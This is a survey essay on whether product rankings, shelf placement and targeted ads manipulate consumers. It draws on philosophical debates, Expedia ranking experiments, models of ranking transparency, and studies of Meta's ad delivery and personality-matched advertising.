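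Shelf placement mostly moves people from one brand to another. Critics of advertising have long made the more serious charge that ads make people want things they would otherwise have been happy without.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith questioned the usual view among economists that a factory provides a benefit when it makes something people want. He argued that if the factory's owner also pays for the advertising that made them want it, satisfying the want is no great achievement, because without the factory there would have been no want to satisfy. He called this the "dependence effect".

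Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. He argued that people learn from others to want nearly everything except food, shelter and sex. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, and novelists help to create the demand for their own work, but this doesn't make literature unimportant. He also argued that no single producer can determine what people want, because each one competes with other producers and with everything else in a person's surroundings.

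Hayek is right that a want can be worth satisfying even if somebody else created it. So Galbraith's supporters need to show that advertisers create wants in an objectionable way. Hayek's point about competition is weaker when applied to a large platform, because a company that ranks every seller's products decides which sellers a customer hears from, which no single seller can do.

Philosophers later asked which ways of creating a want are objectionable. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), Robert Arrington defended advertisers by arguing that a desire is a person's own if he accepts it on reflection, wherever it came from. On this view, a man who sees an advertisement for hair dye, decides he wants to look younger, and is content with that desire is acting autonomously. Arrington also thought that controlling someone means intending to secure all the conditions that will make him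 act, whereas an advertiser only hopes to make a purchase more likely.

Roger Crisp answered in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987) that the man may be content only because he doesn't know how he came to want the dye. The advertisement may have linked dark hair with power without his noticing. Crisp's test is whether the man would reject the desire once he understood where it came from.

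This seems a better test than Arrington's, though learning that a desire began badly won't always make someone give it up. A woman who took up the cello to impress a cellist may laugh about it twenty years later and go on playing. Like other tests that rely on what people want to desire, this one also has the weakness that advertising may have shaped those wishes too.

### Why an honest seller may lose

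Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued in two law articles in 1999 that competition itself pushes even ordinary companies to exploit customers' mistakes. If people treat a price of $9.99 as nearer to $9 than $10, a shop that charges $10 loses sales to one that charges $9.99. Hanson and Kysar called this "market manipulation", which Calo sums up as "nudging for profit".

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made a similar argument in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They noted that supermarket checkout queues tend to be about equally long because shoppers join any short queue they see. Likewise, if customers have a weakness that somebody could profit from, somebody will eventually exploit it.

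*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, 2006) explains why a company may not profit from exposing a competitor's hidden charges. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make, and a company sells it for $60 and recovers the other $40 by overcharging for ink. An honest rival sells a printer for $100 with cheap ink and pays for advertisements explaining the trick. Customers who understand the advertisements do best by buying the $60 printer and getting cheap ink somewhere else, so the rival has paid for advertising that sends them to its competitor.

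The argument works only where customers can avoid the overpriced extra, and in other markets a good reputation may be worth more than the trick. Competition also rewards shops for pleasing people. Calo thinks older forms of market manipulation had only small effects, such as a slightly higher price or an impulse purchase, which limited what companies could gain from them. If software makes exploitation more profitable, the same competitive pressure should produce more of it. But the theory predicts some exploitation in any market, so finding it on a platform doesn't show that the platform caused it.

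### Five claims about software

People have long been alarmed by new methods of selling. Calo recalls a 1905 letter in which Mark Twain hoped that a seller of patent medicine would swallow some of it by mistake. In the late 1950s, Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* warned about psychologists in advertising, and James Vicary's experiments with subliminal advertising caused a panic before others debunked them. The Vicary affair is a good reason to be wary of marketers' claims about their own power.

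Calo nevertheless argues that digital selling differs from what came before, as does the legal scholar Karen Yeung. A "nudge", such as putting fruit in front of the cake, presents options in a way that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), Yeung uses the title word for nudges that software personalises and constantly updates. Between them, they make five claims that a sceptic could dispute.

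Calo's central claim is that software can fit its influence to the individual. He accepts that a good salesperson does this too. She may guess from a customer's watch what he can afford, and an aggressive salesperson may spot a weakness and exploit it. But a salesperson can't rebuild the shop around each customer, and she serves one at a time. Mass advertising reaches millions but shows them much the same thing. Software can reach millions and adapt to each of them, which Calo calls the "systemization of the personal". In an example he takes from research on persuasion, a shopper who likes to follow the crowd sees a toothpaste described as a best seller, while one who worries about missing out sees "while supplies last".

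Supermarkets had already tried a crude form of personalization. In another of the Dominick's experiments, Drèze and colleagues adapted the shelves to what people in different areas bought, and sales rose by 3.9% on average. They had planned four versions, but purchases were so similar across areas that they used only two. One could test whether software does better by comparing sales from a personal list with sales from the best single list for everybody. Higher sales from the personal list would show that personalization works, but it might work simply by helping people find what they like.

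Calo objects only where the interests of company and customer diverge, as when a florist's website charges a woman more because she has just had a fight with her husband. Evidence of such a divergence would be that customers pay more for the same goods, or buy more things they later regret, when the page is tailored to them.

Yeung puts more weight on constant trial and error. She compares Google Maps with a speed hump, which never changes and slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, Google Maps calculates a new route from the car's current position. A hypernudge adjusts this way to one person's behaviour and to patterns across all users. Calo says psychologists have documented a few dozen common errors of judgement by testing one idea at a time, and he expects companies to find thousands more by searching their data.

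Sellers were running trials a century ago. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), Claude Hopkins described how mail-order companies compared versions of an advertisement by counting the coupons that customers returned. Software is faster, since each new layout at Dominick's took about twenty weeks to test. To find out whether the speed matters, a company could freeze one copy of its ranking system and let another go on learning. If the frozen copy did just as well a year later, the constant trials would be adding little. If it fell behind, investigators would need to know what the other copy had learned, because it might have harmlessly kept up with fashions in kettles or discovered which label misleads people.

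A third claim is that platforms control everything a person can see. Yeung notes that a search engine may find hundreds of thousands of relevant pages, but most people look only at the first page or two of results. She also cites a 2015 report that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300. Calo points out that customers never design the website they buy from.

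Customers didn't design supermarkets any more than they design platforms, and supermarkets also left out most of what they could have offered. Manufacturers introduced 15,866 new groceries and health and beauty products in the United States in 1992, and a typical chain took perhaps a third of them. Regularly using three or four different supermarkets protected shoppers. We can therefore compare platforms with supermarkets by what happens when an option disappears. If a platform hides a product and people buy it elsewhere, the platform's control is weak. If total sales of the product collapse, and fall much further than when one supermarket chain stops stocking it, the platform has a kind of control that the supermarket didn't. Measuring this requires sales data from every outlet, since the platform's own records would show a fall in both cases.

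Yeung and Calo also argue that the influence is hard to notice. Companies treat their ranking methods as trade secrets, and each user sees a different page. Calo describes a customer who can't tell whether other people are paying the same price, or whether a small change in a website's layout is meant to make her buy or is just her imagination.

Ranking software is more likely to differ from older persuasion in what outsiders can discover than in what its targets notice. Older persuasion could go unnoticed too. Only 10% of shoppers noticed that Dominick's had rearranged the soup and cereal, and a house seller doesn't hear what his agent tells other clients. But a journalist who suspects a supermarket can look at the same shelf as everyone else, while she can learn little about other people's feeds from her own. Software can, however, keep an exact record of what it showed each person, which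 a salesperson usually doesn't do. One could test whether personal lists hide bias better by planting the same bias on a shared page and in a set of personal ones, then timing how long independent investigators take to find each. If they found both equally fast, personal lists would be no better at hiding it. Giving the investigators the company's records would show how much of the difficulty comes from secrecy.

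The remaining claim is that ranking software can persuade people on a large scale without a human persuader. Yeung observes that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while one change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once. Television advertisements also reached millions at once, as did California's old rule that put incumbents at the top of ballots across the state. But persuading millions of people *individually* used to require many salespeople, who had to be paid and sometimes had moral objections. This limited personal persuasion to expensive things such as houses and cars.

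If software has removed that limit, we would expect sellers to be using pressure tailored to each customer even for toothpaste and phone games, which never earned enough per sale to pay for a salesperson. Software could change many more purchases in total than a salesperson could, even if it were much less likely to persuade each customer. Suppose a salesperson persuades 10 of every 100 customers at a cost of $20 per customer, and software persuades 1 in 100 at a cost of a tenth of a cent per customer. Each sale then costs the company $200 with the salesperson and 10 cents with the software.

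## How much does being listed first change what people look at and buy?

Dominick's could measure the value of a shelf position because it was willing to rearrange its shelves. Online shops rarely shuffle their lists, since a badly ordered list reduces sales. But the travel site Expedia showed hotels in random order for about 30% of 166,039 searches made from November 2012 to June 2013. The records became public through a 2013 contest for ranking software, and economists have used them ever since.

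### Hotels in random order

*The Power of Ranking* (Ursu, 2015), an early draft of the best-known study of these records, explains that Expedia used the random lists to train its ranking software, even though they led to fewer bookings. A hotel's place in a random list has nothing to do with its quality, so these lists interrupt the feedback loop, which helps both the software and researchers.

Hotels near the top got more clicks and bookings even when the order was random, but people who had clicked on a hotel were equally likely to book it wherever it was listed. In the lists that Expedia's software had ordered, Ursu found that people who clicked on hotels near the top were also more likely to book them, as one would expect if the software had put better hotels there. The published version, *The Power of Rankings* (2018), kept the main conclusion that position changes which hotels people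 inspect, but not which of those they book. A hotel in twentieth place loses bookings because few people open its page.

*Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2023) estimated that each step down a randomly ordered list lowered a hotel's chance of a click by about 0.19 percentage points. The average hotel's chance was roughly 4%, so dropping ten places cut it nearly in half. The data leave out searches without any clicks, which makes the 4% too high, but the comparison between positions is still sound.

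### From clicks to dollars

Economists often express position effects in money, which requires a model of how people search. The usual model assumes that a shopper opens a hotel's page if she expects the benefit of looking to outweigh the time and effort. Suppose she has found an acceptable hotel and thinks there is a one in ten chance that another will turn out to be worth $30 more to her. Opening its page is then worth $3 to her on average, so she will click if the time and effort are equivalent to losing $2, but not $4.

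Researchers can estimate, in dollars, the effort of looking further down a list of hotels. They combine how quickly clicks fall off down the list with how readily shoppers give up stars or a good location for a lower price. *The Power of Rankings* put the average position effect at $1.92. Earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered lists, were higher. When a list already puts good hotels first, the records don't show whether a customer stopped at the top because she had found one or because she didn't want to scroll.

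The dollar figure depends heavily on the model. Greminger treats scrolling and clicking as separate actions, and estimates that revealing one more hotel costs a customer only 7 cents. He doesn't put a dollar figure on clicking, because it would depend too much on an assumption about how much hotels' pages can surprise people. Even 7 cents can be enough to stop someone from scrolling, because the next hotel on a list is seldom the one a customer ends up booking, so the expected gain from seeing it is tiny. The pattern of clicks and bookings is much firmer evidence than either dollar figure.

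### Can a list serve the company and the customer?

Expedia takes a share of the price of each booking, so it earns more from a booking at an expensive hotel than at a cheap one. Whether it would earn more overall by listing expensive hotels first depends on how many extra bookings each hotel gains from a higher position.

Suppose a $100 hotel gets three more bookings per thousand searches in first place than in second, and a $200 hotel gets one more. If the site moves the $200 hotel up to first, it gains $200 in bookings from that hotel but loses $300 from the cheaper one, which drops to second. If each hotel got two more bookings in first place, the same swap would gain $400 and lose $200. To maximize booking revenue, the site should therefore list the expensive hotel first when both hotels gain equally from the top place, but not when the cheap one gains many more bookings from it.

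In the random lists, position mattered more for cheap hotels and for hotels with other attractive features. Moving up one place raised the chance of a click by about 0.08 percentage points for a hotel near the bottom of the range in overall appeal, and by more than three times as much for one near the top. Greminger then fitted a search model to the records and simulated the effects of different orders. The table gives the changes compared with random order. "Consumer welfare" is the value customers get from what they choose, minus the price and the cost of searching.

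| Order of the list | Revenue | Number of bookings | Average price of a booking | Consumer welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia's own | +3.79% | +3.98% | −0.19% | +0.35% |
| Best for customers | +9.66% | +13.77% | −3.61% | +0.98% |
| Based on revenue | +14.93% | +8.55% | +5.88% | +0.92% |
| Most expensive first | +3.73% | −5.02% | +9.22% | −0.78% |
| Worst for customers | −8.45% | −11.91% | +3.94% | −1.25% |

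Finding the order that earns the most from thirty hotels is too hard to compute exactly, so the revenue-based order comes from an approximate method that fills the list from the bottom up, each time choosing the hotel that leaves total revenue highest. This order raises revenue by up to 14.93% and still gives customers most of the benefit they would get from the order that is best for them. Putting the most expensive hotels first is bad for customers and a poor way to raise revenue. When Greminger let customers adjust their expectations to the new orders, revenue and the benefit to customers both rose a little more.

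Showing that a company ranks for revenue therefore doesn't show that its list harms customers. If manipulation has to harm its target, the revenue-based list is a weak example. The result doesn't settle the matter for accounts of manipulation based on motive. On Klenk's account, a company that would have used the same order whether or not it helped anyone is still careless. The baseline also matters, because nobody proposes to run a travel site in random order. Compared with the order that is best for them, customers who book pay about 10% more under the revenue-based order, but they get better hotels, so their welfare hardly differs.

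The result also depends on Expedia taking the same share of every booking. The shop that earns $10 on one kettle and $5 on the other has a reason to promote the first regardless of what buyers want, and so does a site that lets sellers pay for a higher place. As Greminger acknowledges, Compiani and colleagues (2023) used the same hotel records but found that ranking for revenue harms customers. Their model allows customers to like a hotel more than they expected after opening its page, and it handles scrolling differently. Nobody has established which of these differences explains the conflicting findings.

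Greminger's simulations also hold hotels' prices fixed. In *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*, Li, Yu and Zhang (2026) present a theoretical model in which sellers respond to the ranking rule, and some of the results reverse. When a marketplace starts to favour low prices, every seller has a stronger reason to cut its price. But shoppers also come across fewer of the more expensive, better products, so they expect to gain less from searching further and settle sooner. Sellers then lose fewer customers when they charge more. If the products differ enough in quality, this second effect can outweigh the first, and every price rises. Li and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens, but it is a reason to distrust any estimate of a new ranking's effect on welfare that assumes sellers won't respond.

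### Effort or belief?

A shopper might click on the first kettle because scrolling to the others takes effort, or because she assumes that the shop lists its best kettle first. The reason matters for the charge of manipulation, because exploiting a mistaken belief about the order is closer to trickery than steering people through their dislike of scrolling. The belief should also be harder to exploit for long, since scrolling will always take effort but customers can learn that the products at the top of the list are no good.

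Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* attributes the effect to the effort of searching. Part of the evidence comes from Expedia pages that included an "opaque" offer, a hotel whose name the customer learns only after booking. The offer pushed the hotels below it down one place, so the hotel Expedia ranked fourth among the ordinary hotels could appear fifth. By comparing these pages with ordinary ones, Ursu could separate the effect of a hotel's distance down the page from the effect of its rank.

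But the same records suggest that customers still expected the hotels to get worse further down the list, even when the order was random. In Greminger's model, customers who expected the hotels to be just as good further down would keep scrolling until they booked something or reached the end. Those who booked nothing would therefore have seen the whole list and clicked evenly across it. Instead, their clicks fell off sharply further down.

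*Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) reports experiments designed to separate the two causes. In the first, 961 people in the United States made ten choices each, every time picking one product from a list of ten new ones. Each product carried two bonuses, which the researchers later paid out in money. One bonus, worth about 20 points, was visible on the list. The other, worth about 40 points on average, appeared only when people clicked on the product, and each click cost a point.

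Fong and colleagues told one group that the order was random. These people had no reason to think the top products were better but still preferred them, which must have been due to effort or the habit of reading downwards. Moving a product down one place put them off about as much as taking 0.3 points from its visible bonus. A second group saw random lists without being told, and behaved much the same way. For a third group, the products with the best hidden bonuses usually came first. Nobody told them this, but they learned it as they went along, and for them one place mattered as much as 0.55 points. Fong and colleagues estimate that effort accounted for 35% of the gap in clicks between the first and tenth products in this group, and the belief that higher products were better accounted for the other 65%.

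The second experiment had 3,533 participants, twenty products on each list and fifteen rounds. After ten rounds in which the best products usually came first, some people's lists switched to random order without warning. In the next round, they were just as likely to click on the first product as people whose lists were still informative, and about 50% more likely than people who knew that the order was random. Shuffling a list without telling anyone therefore doesn't isolate the effect of effort, because people still expect the best products to come first. The $1.92 may reflect that expectation as well as the cost of looking further down the page.

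For other participants, Fong and colleagues moved the two worst products to the top, to imitate a platform that promotes products for its own benefit. People soon began to look further down. A model that attributed the whole position effect to effort predicted that this change would reduce participants' consumer surplus, the value they got minus the cost of searching, by 3.3%. A model that allowed them to learn predicted a loss of 0.84%.

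Real shoppers probably learn more slowly than people in the experiment did. Every click in the experiment showed exactly what a product was worth, and the next round started seconds later. A traveller finds out about one hotel per trip and never learns what the others were like. The lower figure therefore applies better to things that people buy often and can judge quickly, such as coffee. For hotels, or for kettles that people replace every ten years, a shop could exploit a mistaken belief for much longer.

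### People seldom mention position

After the last round, Fong and colleagues asked participants what hidden bonuses they expected at different places on the list. Their answers didn't match how they had clicked. They may have learned without noticing, or they may have found the question confusing.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on Reddit, a site where users post links and vote on them. The researchers showed 585 people in the United States screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, each with ten posts, and people picked one to three that they wanted to read. The researchers rotated the order of the posts, so the same post appeared at the top for some people and lower down for others, almost always between the same two neighbours.

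People picked the post at the top about 36% of the time and a post in the lower half about 23% of the time. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the posts, being in the lower half reduced the odds of selection by about 40%. Yet when the researchers asked people how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and only 4.6% mentioned position. Both findings could be true, because someone who reads from the top and stops after finding three good posts is choosing by content, but only among the posts she has read.

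Position made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. This fits the hotel results, where position affected which pages people opened but not what they did afterwards. It doesn't fit the idea that people take a high position as a sign of quality, but all the posts came from a feed of popular posts, so their order may have added little information about quality.

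Being listed first online has an effect roughly similar in size to good placement in a shop. The top post attracted roughly 50% more readers than a post in the lower half, while the best spot on a supermarket display raised sales by 59% over the worst. The comparison is rough because choosing something to read differs from buying groceries, but these figures give no reason to think that a place at the top of a screen influences people far more than a place at eye level on a shelf.

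### When the order carries information

A shop can use both effort and belief, which have so far looked like rival explanations. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a shop that both steers and informs people by listing a product first.

Suppose a shop sells a familiar kettle and a new one, and earns more on the new one. The familiar kettle is worth 0.5 to every shopper. The new one is worth 1 to a shopper if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't. Each shopper thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it suits her, but the shop can tell from her data whether it does. Some shoppers are in a hurry and buy whatever is listed first. The others, called searchers in the model, can look at the second kettle, but the effort takes 0.15 off the value they get.

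If the new kettle is listed first, a searcher reads its page, which sometimes settles whether it suits her. If the page doesn't settle it, she can buy the new kettle anyway or move on to the familiar one. Buying the new kettle is worth 1 times the probability she assigns to it suiting her, and moving on is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. So she buys the new kettle only if that probability exceeds 0.35, and at 0.3 she moves on.

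If the shop always lists the new kettle first, its place tells her nothing, and her belief stays at 0.3. Now suppose the shop announces a different rule. It will list the new kettle first for every shopper it suits, and for about 80% of those it doesn't suit. Out of 1,000 shoppers, the new kettle suits 300 and comes first for all of them. It also comes first for 557 of the other 700. A searcher who sees it first therefore knows that she is one of 857 people, 300 of whom it suits, and 300 ÷ 857 = 0.35. That is the point at which she no longer has a reason to move on. (At exactly 0.35 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she buys. The shop could tip the balance by using slightly less than 80%.)

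The order persuades a searcher only if she knows the shop's rule for setting it, so disclosing the rule gives the shop a power to persuade that it didn't have before. If the rule were secret, the shop would sell more by also listing the new kettle first for the remaining 143 shoppers. A searcher who realised this would ignore the order, and her belief would go back to 0.3.

The model's results require three conditions, and the example can meet them all:

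- Looking further must cost a searcher less than either kettle's advantage when it is the better one, and cost a hurried shopper more. Both advantages are 0.5 here, so 0.15 is low enough.
- The ratio of hurried shoppers to searchers must be lower than the chance that the new kettle's page leaves the question open.
- The chance that the page settles the question, multiplied by 0.5 × 0.5, must be less than 0.15. The page must therefore settle it less than 60% of the time.

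If the page settles the question 40% of the time and one shopper in five is in a hurry, the ratio in the second condition is 0.25, well below 0.6. The product in the third condition is 0.1.

The paper's Proposition 2 identifies the public rule that earns the shop the most. If the shopper's initial belief is 0.35 or higher, the shop should always list the new kettle first, since searchers will stop there anyway. In a middle range below that, the best rule is the one described earlier, which the paper calls "positive sorting". Below the middle range, a more unusual rule earns more. With these numbers, the middle range runs from about 0.14 to 0.35, so it includes a belief of 0.3. No other numbers that meet the conditions would move its start above 0.175.

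### Who gains when the rule is public?

The next table gives the results for beliefs of 0.3 and 0.1. When its rule is secret, the shop always lists the new kettle first.

| Initial belief | Rule | Shoppers who buy the new kettle | Average value to a searcher | Average value to a hurried shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Secret | 30% | 0.428 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | Public | 68% | 0.449 | 0.371 |
| 0.1 | Secret | 23% | 0.376 | 0.100 |
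| 0.1 | Public | 28% | 0.377 | 0.089 |

At 0.3, the shop and the shoppers as a group both gain. The shop more than doubles its sales of the profitable kettle. The shoppers' gains all come from the 143 in every 1,000 who now see the familiar kettle first because the new one doesn't suit them. The searchers among them no longer lose 0.15 by searching for it, and the hurried ones no longer buy a kettle that is useless to them.

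Even so, slightly more than half of the searchers who buy the new kettle end up with one that doesn't suit them. They made no mistake, since stopping was as good a bet as looking further. But the shop wants to sell a particular kettle, and it has chosen its rule to make the order just encouraging enough that they stop looking. This is persuasion, but it is hard to call it trickery or hidden influence, because shoppers know the rule and draw the right conclusion from it.

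At 0.1, good news would reach too few people to benefit the shop, so its best rule reverses. The shop lists the new kettle first only for people it doesn't suit. The familiar kettle comes first for everyone the new one suits and for a few people it doesn't. A searcher who sees the familiar kettle first can infer that the new one has about a 0.56 chance of suiting her. That is just enough to make her look further, and she buys the new kettle unless its page shows that it doesn't suit her. Hurried shoppers buy the new kettle whenever it is listed first, even though it doesn't suit them.

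This leaves hurried shoppers worse off. Out of every 1,000, the 100 whom the new kettle would have suited now buy the familiar one and get 0.5 instead of 1. Another 78 gain 0.5 each by avoiding a kettle that doesn't suit them, but this doesn't offset the loss. Searchers come out slightly ahead. If reading the page settled the question half the time instead of 40% of the time, they would lose too, because the page would have given them most of the information they got from the order. Transparency therefore helps shoppers when it leads the shop to put suitable products in front of them, but harms them when the shop uses the order to send them looking elsewhere.

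All this assumes that shoppers understand the rule and can work out what it implies. They can clearly use a simple announcement, since the people Fong and colleagues told that the order was random relied less on position than those who had learned to trust the list. But readers of X's published code misunderstood what its weights multiply, and few shoppers would better understand a rule that lists a kettle first for 80% of the people it doesn't suit.

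The shop might also announce a second rule, for a "recommended" label that it can put on either kettle. Boleslavsky and colleagues show that it would then use the label to inform people and always list the new kettle first. At a belief of 0.3, sales of the new kettle would rise to 71%, and shoppers would be no better off than when the ranking rule was secret. The 143 people whom the shop advises to buy the familiar kettle would have to search for it, and those in a hurry wouldn't bother. Boleslavsky and colleagues therefore suggest that laws requiring platforms to explain their rankings should also require them to make the products they recommend easy to find and buy.

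## What do paid placement and ad targeting add to ordinary advertising?

When a manufacturer rented the best shelf in a supermarket, every shopper saw the same display. Online platforms sell each appearance of an ad separately, so two people who open the same page at the same moment can see different ads. The advertiser still designs the ad and describes roughly who should see it, but the platform's software chooses the individuals.

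### How an auction picks the audience

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs an auction every time a user might see an ad. As in other ad auctions, the outcome depends on both the bid and the user's predicted response. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) that the advertiser can ask for purchases instead of clicks, and the software then predicts how likely the user is to buy. Meta also rates the ad's quality, based partly on how users have responded in the past.

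Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, imagine a landscaper in Houston who has one ad about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. Suppose she bids $1 a click for each and aims both at the same local homeowners. The software predicts that a woman who comments on nature photographs has a 3% chance of clicking on the water ad and a 1% chance of clicking on the beauty ad. For a man who posts in craft groups, the chances are reversed. If the best competing ad is worth 2 cents a showing, the woman can see only the water ad and the man only the beauty ad. The landscaper didn't ask for this, and she won't find out, because platforms report results only for broad groups such as age and gender.

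Braun and Schwartz saw this happen in 2018, when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit. They targeted every ad at all Facebook users aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of city hall. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, 49.7% for a data analyst and 47.4% for a patrol officer. These differences are small, but Facebook reported few characteristics besides gender, and the audiences may have differed more on the many others its software uses.

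This makes it harder to say who has manipulated whom. Suppose an online casino aims its ads at all adults and tells the platform that it wants deposits. The software looks for the people most likely to deposit, and may find many who can't control their gambling. If manipulation requires intending to exploit a weakness, perhaps nobody has manipulated these gamblers, since the casino never asked for them and nobody at the platform chose them. On Klenk's view that manipulation is careless influence, both companies could be responsible, because they used a method that brings in deposits and didn't care why it works.

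### Ads matched to personality

Some advertisers do try to exploit what they know about people's minds. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ads work better when they suit the viewer's personality. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and interests that users had publicly endorsed. They had a database of millions of people's Likes and answers to a personality questionnaire. People who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

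In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer advertised to women whose Likes suggested they were introverted or extraverted. Half the ads suited introverts and half suited extraverts, and each group saw both kinds. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people in a week. The second experiment advertised a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention.

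| Audience | Result counted | Per 100,000 people who saw the matching ad | Per 100,000 people who saw the other ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | Purchases | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | Purchases | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| People low in openness | App installs | 956 | 415 |
| People high in openness | App installs | 478 | 537 |

Across both groups of women, matching raised purchases by 54%, or about five extra purchases for every 100,000 women reached. This still mattered to the retailer, whose advertising cost per purchase fell from £15.93 to £8.32 for the extraverted ads and from £10.41 to £7.80 for the introverted ones. Matching made no difference to clicks. For the crossword app, it helped only among people low in openness. The small difference in the other direction among people high in openness could easily be chance.

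The third experiment promoted a puzzle game to people who played similar games and who were, on average, introverted. The company's usual ad promised "intense action". A gentler one began "Phew! Hard day?" and brought 15% more installs. Since both ads went to the same kind of audience, the gentler one may have been more effective with everybody, introverted or not, although Matz and colleagues give evidence that this wasn't the whole explanation.

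### Mistaking the audience for the ad

In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's software might have produced these results by sending the ads to different people. Suppose that, among the extraverted women, the software showed the extraverted ad mainly to those who often buy make-up and the introverted ad to those who rarely do. The extraverted ad would then sell more even if its wording persuaded nobody.

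In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that the software can distort field studies of this kind but thought it highly unlikely to explain their results. To produce the whole pattern in the first experiment, it would have had to favour the extraverted ad among extraverts and the introverted ad among introverts. But this is plausible, because the software picks an audience for each ad separately, using predictions of who will respond to it. In the crossword experiment, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matching ad and 8,926 saw the other. These unequal numbers are a reason for caution, though they don't prove that the two groups differed in other ways.

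This problem, which researchers call "divergent delivery", can arise even in a test that a platform describes as randomised. In an A/B test of two ads, the platform randomly decides which ad each user is *eligible* to see. It then runs its usual auctions to determine which eligible users actually see it.

Braun and Schwartz give an example of how badly this can mislead. An advertiser has two ads, one full of words and one full of numbers. Its audience is made up of "Poets" and "Quants", whom it can't tell apart. The figures below can be read as extra sales per 1,000 people who see the ad.

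| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Extra sales among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are Quants | 42% | 74% |
| Extra sales among all viewers | 20 | 24 |

The words ad works better than the numbers ad on both Poets and Quants. But Quants buy more in response to either ad, and the software shows the numbers ad mostly to them. The words ad therefore averages 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 = 20 extra sales, and the numbers ad averages 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 = 24. The advertiser wrongly concludes that the numbers ad is more persuasive. If 57% of the viewers of each ad had been Quants, the words ad would have averaged 23 extra sales and the numbers ad 20.

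Selection can also make a single ad look more effective than it is. Good targeting shows an ad to people who would have bought the product anyway, just as a good ranking puts books that would sell anyway at the top of the page.

A holdout test avoids this second mistake. Meta's version, called a Lift test, randomly puts some users in a control group and runs the same auctions for them. If the ad being tested wins, the software removes it just before it would appear and shows the runner-up. The people who would have seen the ad are then alike in both groups, apart from chance differences. But a holdout can't by itself show which of two ads is more persuasive, since the software may still show each ad to different kinds of people.

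Burtch and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using 3,204 Lift tests and 181,890 A/B tests from 2025. They compared the groups on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to describe a user when ranking ads. Only 0.16% of the differences in the Lift tests exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, compared with 22% in the A/B tests.

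Three of the researchers work at Meta full-time and a fourth part-time. They argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser usually wants to know how an ad will perform once the software has chosen its audience. That is a fair argument for a shop deciding which ad to run, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether an ad's wording changed people's minds.

Burtch and colleagues also found that advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both ads the same objective, target audience, budget and bidding rule, and by choosing for themselves where the ads appear. Only three tests in their sample met the strictest version of these conditions. The audiences showed no sign of imbalance in those three, or in 17 more that they found over two years. Braun and Schwartz think balance on observable characteristics is not enough, because the software may be selecting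 on others. The 72 numbers from Meta's software partly address this concern, but outside researchers don't have them.

Survey experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide who sees which ad. One experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) used iPhone ads that AI wrote for different personalities. When the ad was written for extraverts, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay $33 more for the phone. But these surveys measure what people say about ads and products, which can differ from what they buy.

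*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) asked people in Britain to rate how persuasive political ads were. It defends the use of such ratings by citing an analysis of earlier studies, which found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and measures of people's attitudes or intentions. Ratings therefore account for only about 17% of the variation in those measures.

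Knowing about the targeting may not protect people much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested political ads that either matched or didn't match people's openness. As the title indicates, the matching ads kept an advantage even when people were warned. This challenges the view that a person who knows about an influence can simply weigh it along with everything else. It also suggests that labeling targeted ads would make their influence less hidden without removing it.

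### Facebook without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of 0.5% of its users. It selects them at random when they join, using their new ID numbers, and never changes the assignment. The group contains roughly 14.5 million people, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026).

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to measure how much ads bother people. In 2022, they surveyed 53,083 users in thirteen countries, some who saw ads and some who didn't, and offered each one a random amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. To encourage honest answers, they told users that some of those who accepted would really get the money, and 113 eventually did.

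Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of users who refused each amount to estimate the offer that half of them would refuse. It was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with ads, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18 or more, about a tenth of what Facebook was worth to the typical user. Either the ads do users little harm, or they bring benefits that make up for the annoyance, such as showing people products they like.

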